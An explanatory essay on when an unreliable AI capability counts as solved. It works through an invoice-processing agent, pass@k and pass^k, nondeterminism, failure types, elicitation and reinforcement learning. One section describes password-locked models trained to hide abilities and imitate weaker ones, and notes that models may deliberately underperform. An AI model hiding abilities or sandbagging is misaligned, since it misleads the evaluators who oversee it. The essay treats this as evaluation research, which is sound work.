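# When an unreliable AI capability counts as solved, and how tasks change at full scale

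## What can it mean to say that an AI system does a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer customers and process business documents. People often report only that a system "can do" a task, which could mean that it succeeded once in a demonstration, did well on average in a test, or worked steadily enough for a business to hand the job over. Capability is what a system can succeed at under stated conditions, though researchers and philosophers disagree on whether occasional success is enough for an ability. Reliability is how dependably the system succeeds across repeated attempts, changed inputs and working conditions.

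### An agent that processes invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month, some as clean PFDs and others as scans or as phone photos of a creased page. It installs an AI agent that has to read the supplier's name, the date, the tax, the total and the bank account number on each invoice, compare them with the original order, enter the result in the accounts and schedule the payment. Researchers have tested real systems on the reading part of this job.

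The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text (and here also images) to produce text in response to an input. The model cannot open an email or pay a bill on its own. The software around it, known as the scaffold or harness, passes it the invoice, gives it tools such as a search of past orders, and carries out the actions it selects. The agent consists of the model and the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a test score measures the two together. The same model may score quite differently in a different scaffold.

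Testers usually measure agents on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scoring needs a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a right output from a wrong one. For the wholesaler, this could be a clerk who compares the output with the paper invoice, or a few lines of code that check whether the items add up to the total. The verifier should check the outcome itself. If an agent reports that it has paid the supplier, the verifier should check whether the correct payment is in the accounts.

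Deployment conditions are the inputs, tools, costs, checks and consequences that the agent faces in real use. In the wholesaler's office, they include coffee stains, duplicate invoices, suppliers who have changed banks, and payments that nobody can reverse.

### At least once, usually, or often enough

If the agent has processed one invoice correctly, we know that it can do the task for at least one invoice, and a demonstration rarely shows more. The claim that it usually succeeds is about a rate, so it needs a sample of invoices to support it. The wholesaler cares most about whether the agent succeeds as often as its use requires. Testing the agent alone can't establish this, because the required rate depends on what a wrong payment costs the wholesaler, how many invoices arrive, and whether a clerk looks at the result before any money moves.

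At a 90% success rate, the agent gets 900 of the month's invoices right and 100 wrong. It may still save a lot of typing if a clerk checks every entry, but without a clerk, 100 errors a month go straight into the accounts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

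All of these claims are vague until someone states their conditions, starting with the set of tasks. "Supplier invoices" could mean last month's whole intake or a dozen files from the largest supplier. The choice made a large difference for an older machine-learning method cited in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026). Of the values the method extracted, 91.86% were right on invoice layouts that had been part of its training, compared with 67.20% on a layout that was new to it.

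The claim must also include a limit on time and attempts. An agent that gets an invoice right on one try in five will probably succeed at least once if the tester allows five tries, but will probably fail if the tester allows only one. Testers therefore report separate figures for success on at least one of several attempts (pass@k) and on all of them (pass^k). Some also rate systems by their time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate.

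Human help is easier to overlook. Someone may have straightened the photograph before the test, reworded the instructions after a bad first run, or told the agent that its first answer was wrong. Any of these may be reasonable in the wholesaler's office, but the result then describes the agent and a helper together, and the wholesaler has to count the helper's wages.

Whether a system does a task also depends on how its output is judged. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on invoices and receipts, and counted a field as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after standardizing date formats and spacing. A comma in place of a decimal point counted as an error, because it can change the amount in an order. By this rule the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 96.5% of the fields right on clean, computer-generated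 invoices.

That is a rate per field, but the wholesaler needs a rate per invoice. If an invoice has ten fields and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten are right is 0.965 to the tenth power, or about 70%. If the errors are concentrated in a few invoices, the share of fully correct invoices will be higher, up to 96.5%. The same test result could therefore be reported as "96% accurate" or, if errors are independent, as "three invoices in ten contain a mistake".

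A poor judging rule can also hide success. Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. It describes how one of the company's models first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research results. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Both changes were made together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. There is no settled standard yet for judging such tasks, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the United States standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

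### Why the same request can bring different answers

Ordinary accounting software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A language model often doesn't, partly because randomness is deliberately built into how it produces text. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. Suppose a smudged digit on an invoice leaves the model with a 60% probability for "3" and 40% for "8". If the software draws in those proportions, about two runs in five will produce an 8.

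A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should in theory be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a model was sent the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

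The answers differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Companies that run language models process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The probabilities for one customer's request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. Thinking Machines then rewrote the code so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The modified code was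 slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds with the usual software took 42 with the faster of two modified versions.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared runs on several kinds of chip and found that the variation hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but was significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The wholesaler's agent will therefore probably read a clearly printed total the same way every time, but may not do so with a smudged one. A repeatable result can still be wrong, as when an agent reads a smudged 3 as an 8 on every run.

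### Chance failures, systematic failures and changed conditions

An average success rate does not show whether failures are spread across all cases or concentrated in one kind. At 90%, the agent gets 100 of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly invoices wrong. Every invoice may carry the same one-in-ten risk, or the 100 may all come from a single supplier whose layout makes the agent fail every time, while the other 900 are safe. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the wholesaler should respond quite differently.

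A chance failure is one where the same invoice succeeds on another try. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. The remedy is to retry. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten risk of failing, a second attempt at the 100 failed invoices should succeed on about 90.

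But retrying works only if a person or program detects that the first attempt failed. Sums that don't add up and failed check digits in international bank account numbers (IBANs) are good signs of an error, but a wrong invoice date may go undetected. The check also has to come before the payment, or the retry may pay the supplier twice.

Retrying doesn't fix systematic failures, where the model always gets one kind of invoice or one field wrong. Berghaus and colleagues found that the models did much worse on IBANs than on other fields, with typical mistakes such as reading a zero as the letter "O". Gómez and Sánchez ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, on 2,400 computer-generated Spanish electricity invoices at 19 different randomness settings. Its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of available values that it finds, stayed between 77.99%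 and 78.57%. The invoice layouts also kept the same order of difficulty at every setting, which suggests that layout rather than luck was the main cause of the errors. The stable average alone would not show this, because the model could have made different mistakes on each run.

The remedy for systematic failures is to route those cases to people. This takes the wholesaler little work if the difficult invoices are easy to recognise in advance, say by the supplier's name, and much more if the agent must try to read each invoice first. Routing may be temporary. When Gómez and Sánchez put three worked examples into the model's instructions, its F1 score rose from 78.39% to 97.61%, though the two figures cover partly different layouts, so some of the gain may come from that difference. A failure that repeats every time can therefore come from poor instructions rather than a lack of ability.

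The agent fails under changed conditions when it handles clean test files well but does worse on scans and photographs. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 document pages, including financial invoices. Each page existed in three versions with the same content: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a real-world one, made for example by photographing a printout with a phone. On average, the models scored 3.34 points out of 100 lower on the digitally degraded pages than on the clean ones, and 11.61 points lower on the real-world ones. The ranking also changed, so a wholesaler that chose its model by the clean test would have picked the wrong one for its photographs. TeleOCR, a specialist document reader, led on clean pages with 87.16 but dropped to 69.08 on the real-world ones. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was sixth on clean pages but lost only 4.24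 points and finished first on the real-world ones.

These points measure how closely the recovered text, tables and formulas match the original, so a loss of 11.61 does not mean that 11.61% more invoices fail. One wrong digit in the total barely changes the score but makes the payment wrong. Still, accuracy clearly fell, and the remedy is to test on the wholesaler's own scans and photographs, in roughly the proportions in which they arrive. The test should also vary the wording of the request, because Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled simulated technical faults well, while many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

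The three kinds of failure can overlap. A poor scan may make the model give either of two digits from run to run, so a failure caused by a changed condition looks like chance. To tell them apart, the wholesaler would have to run the same invoices several times, sort the failures by supplier and field, and compare clean and scanned copies of the same page.

### Why forecasters care

Suppose the wholesaler does all this and publishes the results. The agent handles 99% of clean invoices and 93% of photographed ones without help, but it always fails on invoices from one supplier. Two forecasters had bet on whether AI would "process supplier invoices" by the end of the year. One says yes, because the agent does nearly all the work and a clerk deals with the exceptions. The other says no, because the wholesaler still pays a clerk and would not let the agent run alone. Both accept all the results.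 More testing would not settle their disagreement, because it is about whether "process" means usually succeeding or succeeding often enough to work unattended.

Researchers face the same problem with real results. In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier draft of the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that some people may tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time even if its errors are completely unpredictable. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they want 99.9% to 99.999% before they would stop worrying about reliability. At 1,000 invoices a month, 99% means ten errors a month, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one in about eight years. Whether paying invoices counts as high-stakes work is also a matter of judgment, and probably depends on the size of the invoices.

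The choice of reliability threshold also changes the expected date. The essay rejects a straight-line projection of the reliability scores so far, which would reach 100% in about three years. Its authors expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. If equal difficulty means equal time, a forecaster starting from 90% should expect to wait twice as long for 99.9% as for 99%.

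## When a system fails, how can one tell whether the ability is missing?

The wholesaler's agent fails on every invoice from one supplier. The model may be unable to read that layout, or it may read it well enough but fail because an instruction is vague or the scaffold shrinks each page before the model receives it. The wholesaler can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but will probably have to wait for a better model if the ability is missing. A forecaster who confuses the two will be wrong about when the problem will be solved. Testers try to tell them apart by elicitation, which means bringing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training.

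### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar. Someone can also perform well without competence, as when a student copies the right answers in an exam.

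The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). The same test can hold back a person and a machine in different ways, so a gap between their scores need not reflect a gap in ability. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

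Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions. They call causes of failure outside that capacity auxiliary factors, and describe three kinds. The first is an extra demand made by the test, such as having to explain a judgment. The second is too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers, and gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. The third is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general method, but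 answers it had memorised earlier still interfered.

The linguist Roni Katzir takes the opposite view in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), treating a language model's failures as failures of competence. A person's slips can come from limited time or memory, but he argues that a model has no comparable gap between ability and performance. The glow-stick result is evidence against a general version of this claim, because the same model got the same sentence right when given more computation. Katzir also wrote before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He may still be right about many individual failures, so each one needs testing.

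### What a model does when it "tries"

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) starts from an old idea in philosophy that having an ability means you would succeed if you tried. In their version, which they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, some settings, perhaps tools) in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

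A model tries to do a task, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't require a will. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test: the output should change when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it will give a different answer when the 23 becomes 24, and it will still answer 57 when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and it does, the answer to 23 + 34 is still correct. But the answer stays at 57 when the 23 becomes 24, so the model is repeating a number rather than adding.

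The condition about trying excludes successes that come from memory or a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed that it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and that its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. The analysis that Harding and Sharadin call orthodox has no condition about trying. It credits a model with the ability to do any task at which it reliably succeeds in some circumstances, so it would credit a model that had memorised the test.

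The same condition keeps refusals from counting as inability. On this account, a model trained not to write hate speech usually still has the capability, because the training mostly changed how often it tries.

On this account, a capability can be "present but unreliable" only if the system is reliable under some conditions and unreliable under others. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads smudged totals correctly 60% of the time, no prompt, tool or setting improves on that, and 60% is too low to count as reliable. Then the agent lacks the capability. If it instead reads the totals reliably with three worked examples in its prompt, and unreliably without them, it has the capability but fails under the wholesaler's current prompt. Harding and Sharadin set no general number for "reliably". They say the threshold depends on the capability, and that for a harmful one such as producing hate speech,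 even a single success may be a concern.

The test for trying also works poorly for chance failures. If the agent reads a smudged digit as 3 on some runs and 8 on others, its output may change after a harmless rewording. Taken literally, the test would then discard those runs as non-attempts, although the wholesaler would count them as errors. Harding and Sharadin concede that the test is coarse and offer it as one option among several. They also warn against claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of cases.

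On a simpler kind of account, a system can do a task if its success rate under stated conditions meets a chosen threshold. Time horizons are defined this way. The agent can read smudged totals if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 80%. This avoids having to decide what the model was trying to do, but it counts refusals as failures and memorised answers as successes. The threshold also can't be too low. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of producing a perfect invoice entry, but nobody would say it can do the accounts.

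The threshold account is probably more useful for forecasting, because it requires people to state a number. The conditional account is better for diagnosing a failure, because an agent that never attempted the task needs a different remedy from one that tried and failed.

### Asking differently, and reading the probabilities

The easiest test is to change the wording or the answer format. If the system then succeeds, the first failure came from the way the tester asked or scored the question. This is probably what happened when Gómez and Sánchez added three worked examples and invoice-reading scores rose by about 19 points. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly because they get the model to attempt the right task. Asking the model to reason step by step, by contrast, raises its chance of success once it attempts that task.

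Models respond differently to the same prompt, so comparing them on identical wording may partly measure which model the wording suits. Liang and colleagues kept prompts the same for all models in HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, because they regard prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin would instead give each model the prompt that works best for it, and use the test for whether a model is trying to rule out prompts that give the answer away. This suits a question about ability, though HELM's approach suits a buyer whose staff will all type the same request.

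Rewording can't prove that an ability is missing, because a tester can try only a few of the possible wordings.

Another test measures the probabilities a model assigns to sentences instead of using its written answer. Hu and Frank tested grammar both ways. They asked a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, and they also measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The two methods gave different results, and the direct measurement often gave better ones. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that asking the question adds an irrelevant demand, because a model can track grammar without being able to judge it when asked.

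The wholesaler could use this test on a smudged digit if its AI supplier discloses the model's probabilities. Suppose the true digit is 3 and the agent enters an 8. A 45% probability for "3" would suggest that the model picked up much of the relevant information and only narrowly got the digit wrong, while a probability near zero would point to a misreading. The test works best for short answers with a few clear alternatives. It doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the wrong digit still goes into the accounts.

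### Adding tools or a better scaffold

Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The paper compares the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. A model that can write and run a short program can avoid the problem, because the program processes the individual letters.

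Tools make the result harder to interpret when people disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and note that people also have to keep count but can look back at the printed alphabet as they go.

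A model that succeeds with code has shown that it can reason by analogy if counting is a separate skill, but if keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle, the code has done some of the reasoning. The experiment can't show which view is right, so testers should state what the ability includes before they let the model use code.

The harness a model runs in can matter as much as any single tool. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and nearly all of them in a harness its developer built to manage its context (the material available to it at each step). Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model lacked the ability to solve the other 40%.

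The score with the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, and the other score shows what this model can do with software designed around it. Since an agent is a model and its harness together, the two scores belong to different agents. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest treating very complex scaffolding as part of a new model. A wholesaler that buys the model without the better harness shouldn't expect the better result.

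### Supplying the missing steps

An agent may also fail at a task because it got an earlier step wrong. To decide whether an invoice matches its order, the wholesaler's agent has to read both totals and then compare them. If it reports a mismatch that isn't there, a tester can type in the correct totals and ask again. If the agent now answers correctly, it can compare totals, and it probably misread one of them the first time.

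Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, turned this idea into a benchmark for models that handle images and video as well as text. They broke ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and mapped which depended on which. For each smaller task they measured the chance of success in three situations:

- Natural capability is the success rate when the model gets no help.
- Intrinsic capability is the success rate when the prompt contains correct answers to all the earlier steps on which the task depends.
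- Resilience capability is the success rate when the prompt contains wrong answers to those steps.

A large gap between natural and intrinsic capability suggests that the model can do the task but fails at an earlier step. If intrinsic capability is also low, the model is failing at the task itself or at an earlier step that the researchers didn't list. The share of errors that the correct answers remove is the gain divided by the original error rate, or (intrinsic − natural) / (1 − natural). The averages for 12 models were as follows.

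| Type of task | Natural | Intrinsic | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks, such as planning an action. When they were given the earlier steps, those tasks moved from last place to second, so weak reasoning may not explain the low scores. Most spatial and temporal errors remained, so those abilities are more likely to be missing. The four strongest models also then scored almost the same as each other on perception tasks and on cognitive tasks, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from earlier steps.

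Showing the models wrong answers lowered the scores of all 12 on perception and spatial tasks, as one would expect, but raised the scores of ten of them on cognitive tasks. A wrong answer can't repair an earlier mistake, but it may show the model how to divide up the problem, as a correct answer would too. The 54% figure therefore probably overstates how many cognitive failures began with an earlier error. In the longest chains of planned actions, wrong answers to the previous step helped about as much as correct ones.

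The wholesaler could still use the method to decide what to fix first. Supplying only the most helpful earlier answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer rarely belonged to the step on which the model scored worst. In one example, supplying it raised accuracy on the final task from 27% to 65%, but the model had scored lower on a different step, so ranking the steps by their separate scores would have picked the wrong one to fix. The same method could distinguish bad planning from bad execution in longer jobs.

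### Fine-tuning, and abilities hidden on purpose

The strongest of these tests is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples. The wholesaler could collect a few dozen of the difficult supplier's invoices, add the correct entries and train the model on them. If the agent then succeeds, the training either brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

Researchers have tested how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding abilities in models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. Without the password the models looked weak, but the researchers knew the ability was there. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability,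 and could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and needs no demonstrations, often worked too.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, used a training method that made the hidden ability harder to recover. Prompting still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a coding task. A tester who tried only prompts on the coding task would have wrongly concluded that the ability was missing.

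These experiments may make fine-tuning look better than it is, because each model had a complete ability that only needed to be switched on. A few demonstrations may not bring out an ability that is half formed or that depends on a skill the model never learned. Good demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, and such a person is easy to find for invoices but may not exist for research that no human has managed. A model may also underperform deliberately, which makes any failed test weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

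Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success doesn't directly show what the original model could do. They accept the success as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning requires.

Two clues besides quantity can help. If the wholesaler trains the agent on one supplier's invoices and the agent also improves on another supplier's unfamiliar layout, it can't simply have memorised that layout from the examples. The wholesaler could also give the same training to an older model known to read invoices badly. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. Some cases will fall in between, where a model has most of what it needs and the training supplies the rest.

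Someone asking what a released model can do today needs to know whether the examples revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. A forecaster asking when businesses will automate their invoices can largely ignore the distinction, because a few dozen examples are easy to provide either way.

### How much elicitation do published tests include?

Many published failures come from tests that made little effort to elicit the ability, or from models that were already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is more than the 7.9 points between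 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' lag was growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusually careful, or the assumed dates may often be too late, making the models look more outdated than they were.

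The audit also found that papers often leave out the test conditions. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Neither finding shows that any particular result was wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models or better scaffolds, so they don't know how many failures would have disappeared. But a reader who finds "AI cannot do this" in an abstract should check which model the researchers used and what they let it do.

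### What a failed test is worth

Grzankowski and colleagues describe the usual argument from failure as an inference to the best explanation. If a model had the ability, it should succeed across all the tasks the ability covers. When it fails on some of them, the ability becomes a less likely explanation for its successes on the others. The argument weakens when something else explains the failure equally well. For example, people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude that people use a shortcut that misleads them in some cases, rather than that they are unable to reason about probability.

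A failure should lower the estimated probability that a model has an ability more when the test was more likely to reveal that ability if it existed. Suppose the wholesaler starts out thinking it equally likely that the model can or can't read the difficult layout, and tries only a couple of rewordings, which would reveal an existing ability one time in five. In 100 such situations, the model would lack the ability in 50 and fail in all of them. It would have the ability in the other 50, but still fail in 40. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is therefore 40 out of 90, or about 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

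If the wholesaler also tried better scans, more computation, the missing steps and fine-tuning, and together these revealed an existing ability four times in five, they would miss it in only ten of the 50 cases. A failure would then lower the probability that the ability exists to 10 out of 60, or about 17%. Only tests that never miss an existing ability could lower it to zero. Nobody knows the detection rate for an ordinary invoice agent. The password experiments give some idea of it, but only for abilities that researchers hid on purpose.

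## What do repeated trials show that a single score hides?

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handling a wholesaler's invoices fails by chance or always on the same ones. Testers can tell the two apart by running the same tasks repeatedly and calculating pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

### At least one success, or no failures

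pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Testers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average each measure across the benchmark. With one attempt per task (k = 1), both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

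Nobody knows the true p, so testers have to estimate both figures from recorded runs. The obvious way is to run a task ten times, count six successes and put 0.6 into the formulas. But this gives a pass^k that is too high on average, because an overestimate of p raises p^k by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. It also gives a pass@k that is too low. Testers avoid both errors by working out what would happen if they drew k of the n recorded runs at random, without putting any back. If c of the n runs succeeded:

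- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) and the second from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Ten runs with six successes give 45 possible pairs of runs. Six pairs contain only failures and 15 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The simple formulas, with a success rate of 0.6, would give 84% and 36%.

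### Two agents that both average 60%

Two agents could each get 60% of the wholesaler's invoices right in different ways. Agent A has a 60% chance of getting any invoice right, and its tries are independent. Agent B gets the same 600 of the 1,000 monthly invoices right on every try and the other 400 wrong.

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

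Agent A has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of failing five times in a row and about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. For Agent B, the number of tries makes no difference.

Agent A suits jobs where a check can identify a correct attempt. With a perfect check and up to five tries per invoice, it would finish about 990 of the 1,000 invoices, while Agent B would still finish 600. Agent B suits jobs where the wholesaler can recognise the 600 easy invoices in advance, perhaps by supplier, let the agent process them unattended, and give the rest to a clerk. Without a check, Agent A puts about 400 errors a month into the accounts, and the clerk can't learn where to look for them because any invoice could be wrong.

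If the wholesaler can neither check the entries nor recognise the easy invoices, the two agents are about equally useless to it. Both score about 60% on a single test run, but a second run of the same invoices distinguishes them, because Agent B gets 60% of the invoices right both times and Agent A only 36%. Real agents fall somewhere between the two, with some tasks they always complete, some they never complete and some they complete only sometimes.

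### When one success in many attempts is enough

A high pass@k shows that the right answer is usually among the attempts, but someone still has to find it. A programmer with good automatic tests can run 100 attempts at a bug fix and keep one that passes. A manager who asks for 100 versions of a sales forecast has no such test and has to choose some other way. Voting between attempts can help, but only under certain conditions, which are discussed with the splitting of tasks into pieces.

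The check also has to be more accurate when successes are rarer. Suppose the agent retries an invoice until a check accepts the entry, and the check accepts every right entry but also a share f of wrong ones. If the agent is right on a share p of tries, the share of accepted entries that are right is p / (p + f(1 − p)). With f at 2%, about 99% of accepted entries are right when the agent is right on 60% of tries. That falls to about 72% when it is right on 5% of tries, and to about 5% when it is right on one try in 1,000, even though pass@k still approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

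With enough attempts, random guessing can also succeed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it finds the right answer within ten tries 94% of the time. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of finding the answer within 1,000 tries. Harding and Sharadin's program that picks words at random would eventually write a perfect invoice entry too. A high pass@k is therefore better evidence of an ability when k is small and the answer is hard to reach by chance, as with a working computer program.

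*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how many more problems the models of that time could solve with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. These scores are now out of date, but choosing the right attempt is still a problem. On school-level mathematics problems, Llama 3 models produced a right answer to over 95% of them within 10,000 attempts. But selecting answers by voting, or with reward models that score answers by how good they look, stopped improving after several hundred attempts, so many of the right answers were not selected.

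The software result also depended on the benchmark's hidden tests, which Brown and colleagues used to count successes. A working programmer might not have such tests. On 11.3% of the problems, the benchmark's tests could give different results for the same code.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them more dependable?

Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, using pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better when given one or a few attempts per problem, but the original versions caught up and then overtook them when given many, often hundreds.

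Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems before training. Afterwards it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. Its average success rate rises from 5% to 72%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve all ten and the trained one only eight. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

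Guessing may also explain the untrained models' late gains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. By this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts, though the result depends on the language model that judged the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the untrained models' reasoning themselves and found sound solutions to most of the hard problems they examined, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

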